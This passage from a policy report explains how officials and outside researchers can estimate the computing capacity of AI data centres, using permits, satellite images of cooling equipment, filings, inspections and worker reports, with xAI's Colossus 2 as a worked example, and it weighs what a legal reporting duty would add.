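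The bigger problem is that a site can generate its own power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1,300 megawatts of generating capacity for the neighbouring Colossus 2 site and says that only Colossus 1 has grid power. An official who looked only at grid connections would have missed Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Other companies' records can help. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a publicly traded company that supplies the turbines, has said that xAI claimed 1,140 megawatts of its planned capacity, according to The Decoder's *SemiAnalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*.

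Building and air permits describe a site before it exists. Data centres normally need an air permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often gives the number of generators and the power of each. It may also include the owner's name, the address and blueprints. Adding up the generators' power gives a rough estimate of the site's peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because some of the largest new sites have much less backup power than their peak demand.

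Owners also change their plans, and some build more than their permits allow. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024, but aerial photographs showed 35 the following spring. FAS calls this a clear violation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints and received a permit for 15 permanent ones in July 2025. In Mississippi, where the turbines for Colossus 2 stand, regulators let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit, so the full permit paperwork could have come long after the chips were delivered.

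### Estimating capacity from satellite images

A data centre's roof hides its chips, but the equipment that cools them usually stands outside, where it can be photographed. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use the cooling equipment to estimate a data centre's capacity.

Researchers have located AI data centres by starting with announcements, news reports and permits, then looking for the sites in satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, the researchers also found unlisted Amazon and Microsoft data centres nearby.

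Next they count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. The relationship between these features and cooling capacity comes from the specifications of hundreds of products. The power used by the computing equipment, or IT power, is then:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers rely on the company's own statements about chip types if it has made any. Otherwise, they assume that the site contains the chips the owner was buying about three months earlier. To estimate the number of chips, they divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. They then multiply that number by the chip's rated speed.

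At a Google site in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are rougher than that. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Another analysis suggests that 80% of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The researchers adjusted the model using some of the same comparisons, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

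Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Wisconsin site, far too much for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method doesn't yet work for Amazon's standard building, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, because it has no obvious cooling fans outside.

Images are most useful for checking construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and FAS estimates that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images are less useful once a site is running, because little changes outside. Epoch AI also uses thermal images from drones to judge whether a data centre has started operating, but chips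 give off heat whether they are training a model or serving users.

### What outsiders worked out about Colossus 2

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and then disclosed details of its clusters in the filing for its stock-market listing. The table compares what outsiders could see at Colossus 2 with what the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said about it. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which quotes the filing.

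| Date of the outside evidence | What outsiders estimated | What SpaceX or Musk stated |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts | First cluster: about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts |
| January 2026 | Cooling for about 350 megawatts | One gigawatt, in a post by Musk |
| April 2026 | New cooling consistent with a second cluster | Second cluster: 110,000 GB300 chips and 220 megawatts |
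| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power, generation for about 900 | Next phase: at least 220,000 more GB300 chips and over 400 megawatts |

The estimate for the first cluster was within about 5% of the filing. SemiAnalysis's earlier estimate of how many chips the site could cool matched the filing too.

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk posted that xAI's Colossus 2 was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site couldn't cool the 550,000 chips that a gigawatt implied, even in winter, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). SpaceX's later *S-1/A* (2026) supports Epoch AI, because it puts Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together at approximately 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power". However, the same filing claims that xAI was the first company to deploy a gigawatt-scale training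 cluster.

Only one of the two estimates for June 2026 is independent of SpaceX. The three clusters in the company's filing add up to 830 megawatts, which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers alone. Adding Epoch AI's standard 14% allowance for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts, the IT power it now lists for Colossus 2. That number therefore comes from SpaceX's own figures, and an official couldn't use it to check them. The independent estimate, 850 megawatts, is based on the cooling equipment and is about 10% lower, which is still good agreement.

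Musk's post and Khazna's announcement both overstated how much each company had built. A developer that wanted to hide computing power from BIS would understate it, which is harder to catch. In January 2026 Colossus 2 had cooling for about 350 megawatts, but Epoch AI puts its IT power that month at only 239 megawatts. If SpaceX had reported just its first 110,000 chips to BIS, the extra cooling might have looked like evidence of hidden hardware, but it was probably there for the second cluster, which Epoch AI counts from April.

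Estimates based on cooling equipment can also be temporarily too low. When xAI removed some chillers at Colossus 1 in September 2025 while installing cooling towers, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lowered its power estimate from 340 to 268 megawatts for a few weeks, though the chips may well have stayed in the building. Anthropic's announcement that it would rent the site provided another check. It cited more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, slightly fewer than the 230,000 in earlier reports.

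### From megawatts to operations per second

Even an exact power figure is consistent with a wide range of computing capacities, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The table converts 100 megawatts into 8-bit operations per second. The first three rows use Epoch AI's estimates for real sites. The last uses Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site, and Nvidia may count power differently from Epoch AI.

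| Site | Chips | Operations per second from 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 in September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 2.3 × 10^20 |
| Nvidia's planned site | Nvidia Rubin | 7.0 × 10^20 |

New Carlisle uses 1,037 megawatts of power, more than any other AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, but Colossus 2 has about a third more computing capacity.

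Suppose an official learns from a utility that a tenant has 60 megawatts of computing equipment. If the chips are H100s, the equipment can perform about 0.85 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, just below the order's threshold. With the chips used at Colossus 2, the figure would be 1.4 × 10^20, and with Rubins 4.2 × 10^20. The official would therefore need to know which chips the tenant had bought to tell whether it had to report.

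The range from H100s to Rubins is fivefold in 8-bit arithmetic but only a little over twofold in 16-bit, so Rubin's speed at lower precision accounts for much of the 8-bit range. The installation date narrows the range further, because a building could not have been filled with Rubins in 2024. A sales record would settle which chips the building holds.

### Inspectors and staff

Inspectors could count the chips inside the building. If the 440,000 chips that SpaceX has described at Colossus 2 are in Nvidia's standard racks of 72, they fill about 6,100 racks, which a small team could count in a few days. The inspectors could open a random sample of the racks to confirm the type of chip and compare serial numbers with the maker's sales records. They would learn nothing about clusters elsewhere, and BIS would need staff for the inspections.

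Employees can reveal sites that an inspector wouldn't know to visit. The Future of Life Institute asked BIS for a confidential channel through which workers at AI companies could report national security risks without telling their employers. Its main concern was dangerous abilities in models, but it also wanted to catch companies that filed intentionally misleading reports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary reporting pathway for third parties as well as company staff in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

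A reporting channel open to people outside the developer suits clusters better, because many of those who know about a new data centre aren't the developer's employees. Electricians, delivery drivers and security guards can see a building filling up with servers, and they don't need to know anything about AI to report it. They may get the number or type of chips wrong, but BIS could look for the building in satellite images the same day. People who had signed confidentiality agreements would probably need legal protection. The channel would work less well for small sites, where fewer people know and an employer could more easily guess who had talked.

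### How much public tracking covers

The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had about 500 systems but covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2025. It relied heavily on company announcements and existing lists, so its coverage depended on what owners chose to publish. By a rough comparison with public claims, it included about 43% of Meta's H100s, 14–25% of Microsoft's, none of Amazon's, and fewer than 4% of Google's TPUs.

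They also looked for the hardware behind the 25 largest known training runs. About half had a plausible match in the dataset, but only a third had official confirmation that the developer had used that system. Companies sometimes like the publicity from a large cluster, but they may prefer to keep rivals uncertain about what they have.

Epoch AI's newer tracking, which uses images and permits, covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It lists 96 sites with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. If unlisted sites get about as much computing from each megawatt, they have roughly another 18 gigawatts in total, with a range of 4 to 35.

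Some of that is in small sites that nobody would need to report. But Epoch AI warns that the list is missing many data centres below 100 megawatts, and at Colossus 2's ratio a site needs only about 43 megawatts to reach the order's threshold in 8-bit. The list also over-represents the United States and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

### Registers that already exist

The European Union has the broadest compulsory register of data centres. Its energy-efficiency rules require those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for about 360 H100s, to report to a European database each year. The reports cover floor area, installed power, electricity and water use, waste heat and renewable energy. They also include server capacity, but as a general performance score rather than a count of AI chips or their FLOP/s. An official could use the register to find large sites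 but would then have to ask what was in them. The public sees only combined figures, such as national totals.

The US Energy Information Administration collects utilities' electricity sales by broad type of customer and surveys a sample of commercial buildings about their energy use and equipment. These surveys help estimate how much electricity data centres use in total, but they don't produce a list of sites or record computing power in FLOP/s.

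American export rules come closer to what Biden's order asked for, but they apply to data centres abroad. In 2024 BIS created a programme that lets approved foreign data centres receive advanced American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the operators must file reports and allow visits by American officials. BIS can calculate a site's computing power from the types and numbers of chips shipped there. The United States can therefore check the capacity of an approved foreign data centre better than that of a domestic one.

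### What would a reporting duty add?

A duty to report would tell the government little about where the very largest sites are, because Epoch AI already publishes the names, owners and approximate capacities of Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle and Microsoft's Atlanta site. A report would replace an estimate of power with the number and type of chips, which removes most of the uncertainty about capacity. It could also give the date when each group of chips began operating and the speed of the links between sites, which satellite images don't show.

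The duty would add more for sites of 20 to 100 megawatts, because there are many of them, they look less distinctive from above, and local newspapers may not cover them much. For example, the 32,500 H100s that could pass the model threshold in 90 days need only about 45 megawatts. The order's threshold would have missed them, so the duty would need a lower threshold to fill this gap.

Public evidence also depends partly on what companies are willing to disclose. SpaceX gave chip counts for Colossus 2 because it was selling shares. A private company can withhold such figures, which would make outsiders' estimates of its chips less accurate.

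A legal duty to report would also give officials something to enforce. At present, an American company that builds a huge cluster without telling the government breaks no reporting rule. If reporting were required, a satellite image could show that the company had left a cluster out of its report. An executive who can go to prison for a false report also has more reason to get the numbers right than one posting on social media.

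BIS could check owners' reports against the public list. If outsiders had found 40 American sites above the threshold and owners had reported 38 of them, BIS could start by asking about the missing two. That 95% match would probably overstate how complete the reports were overall, because owners have the most reason to report sites that everyone already knows about. BIS would get a fairer estimate by checking the reports against sites that it had found through chip makers' sales records or its own satellite images and had never made public.
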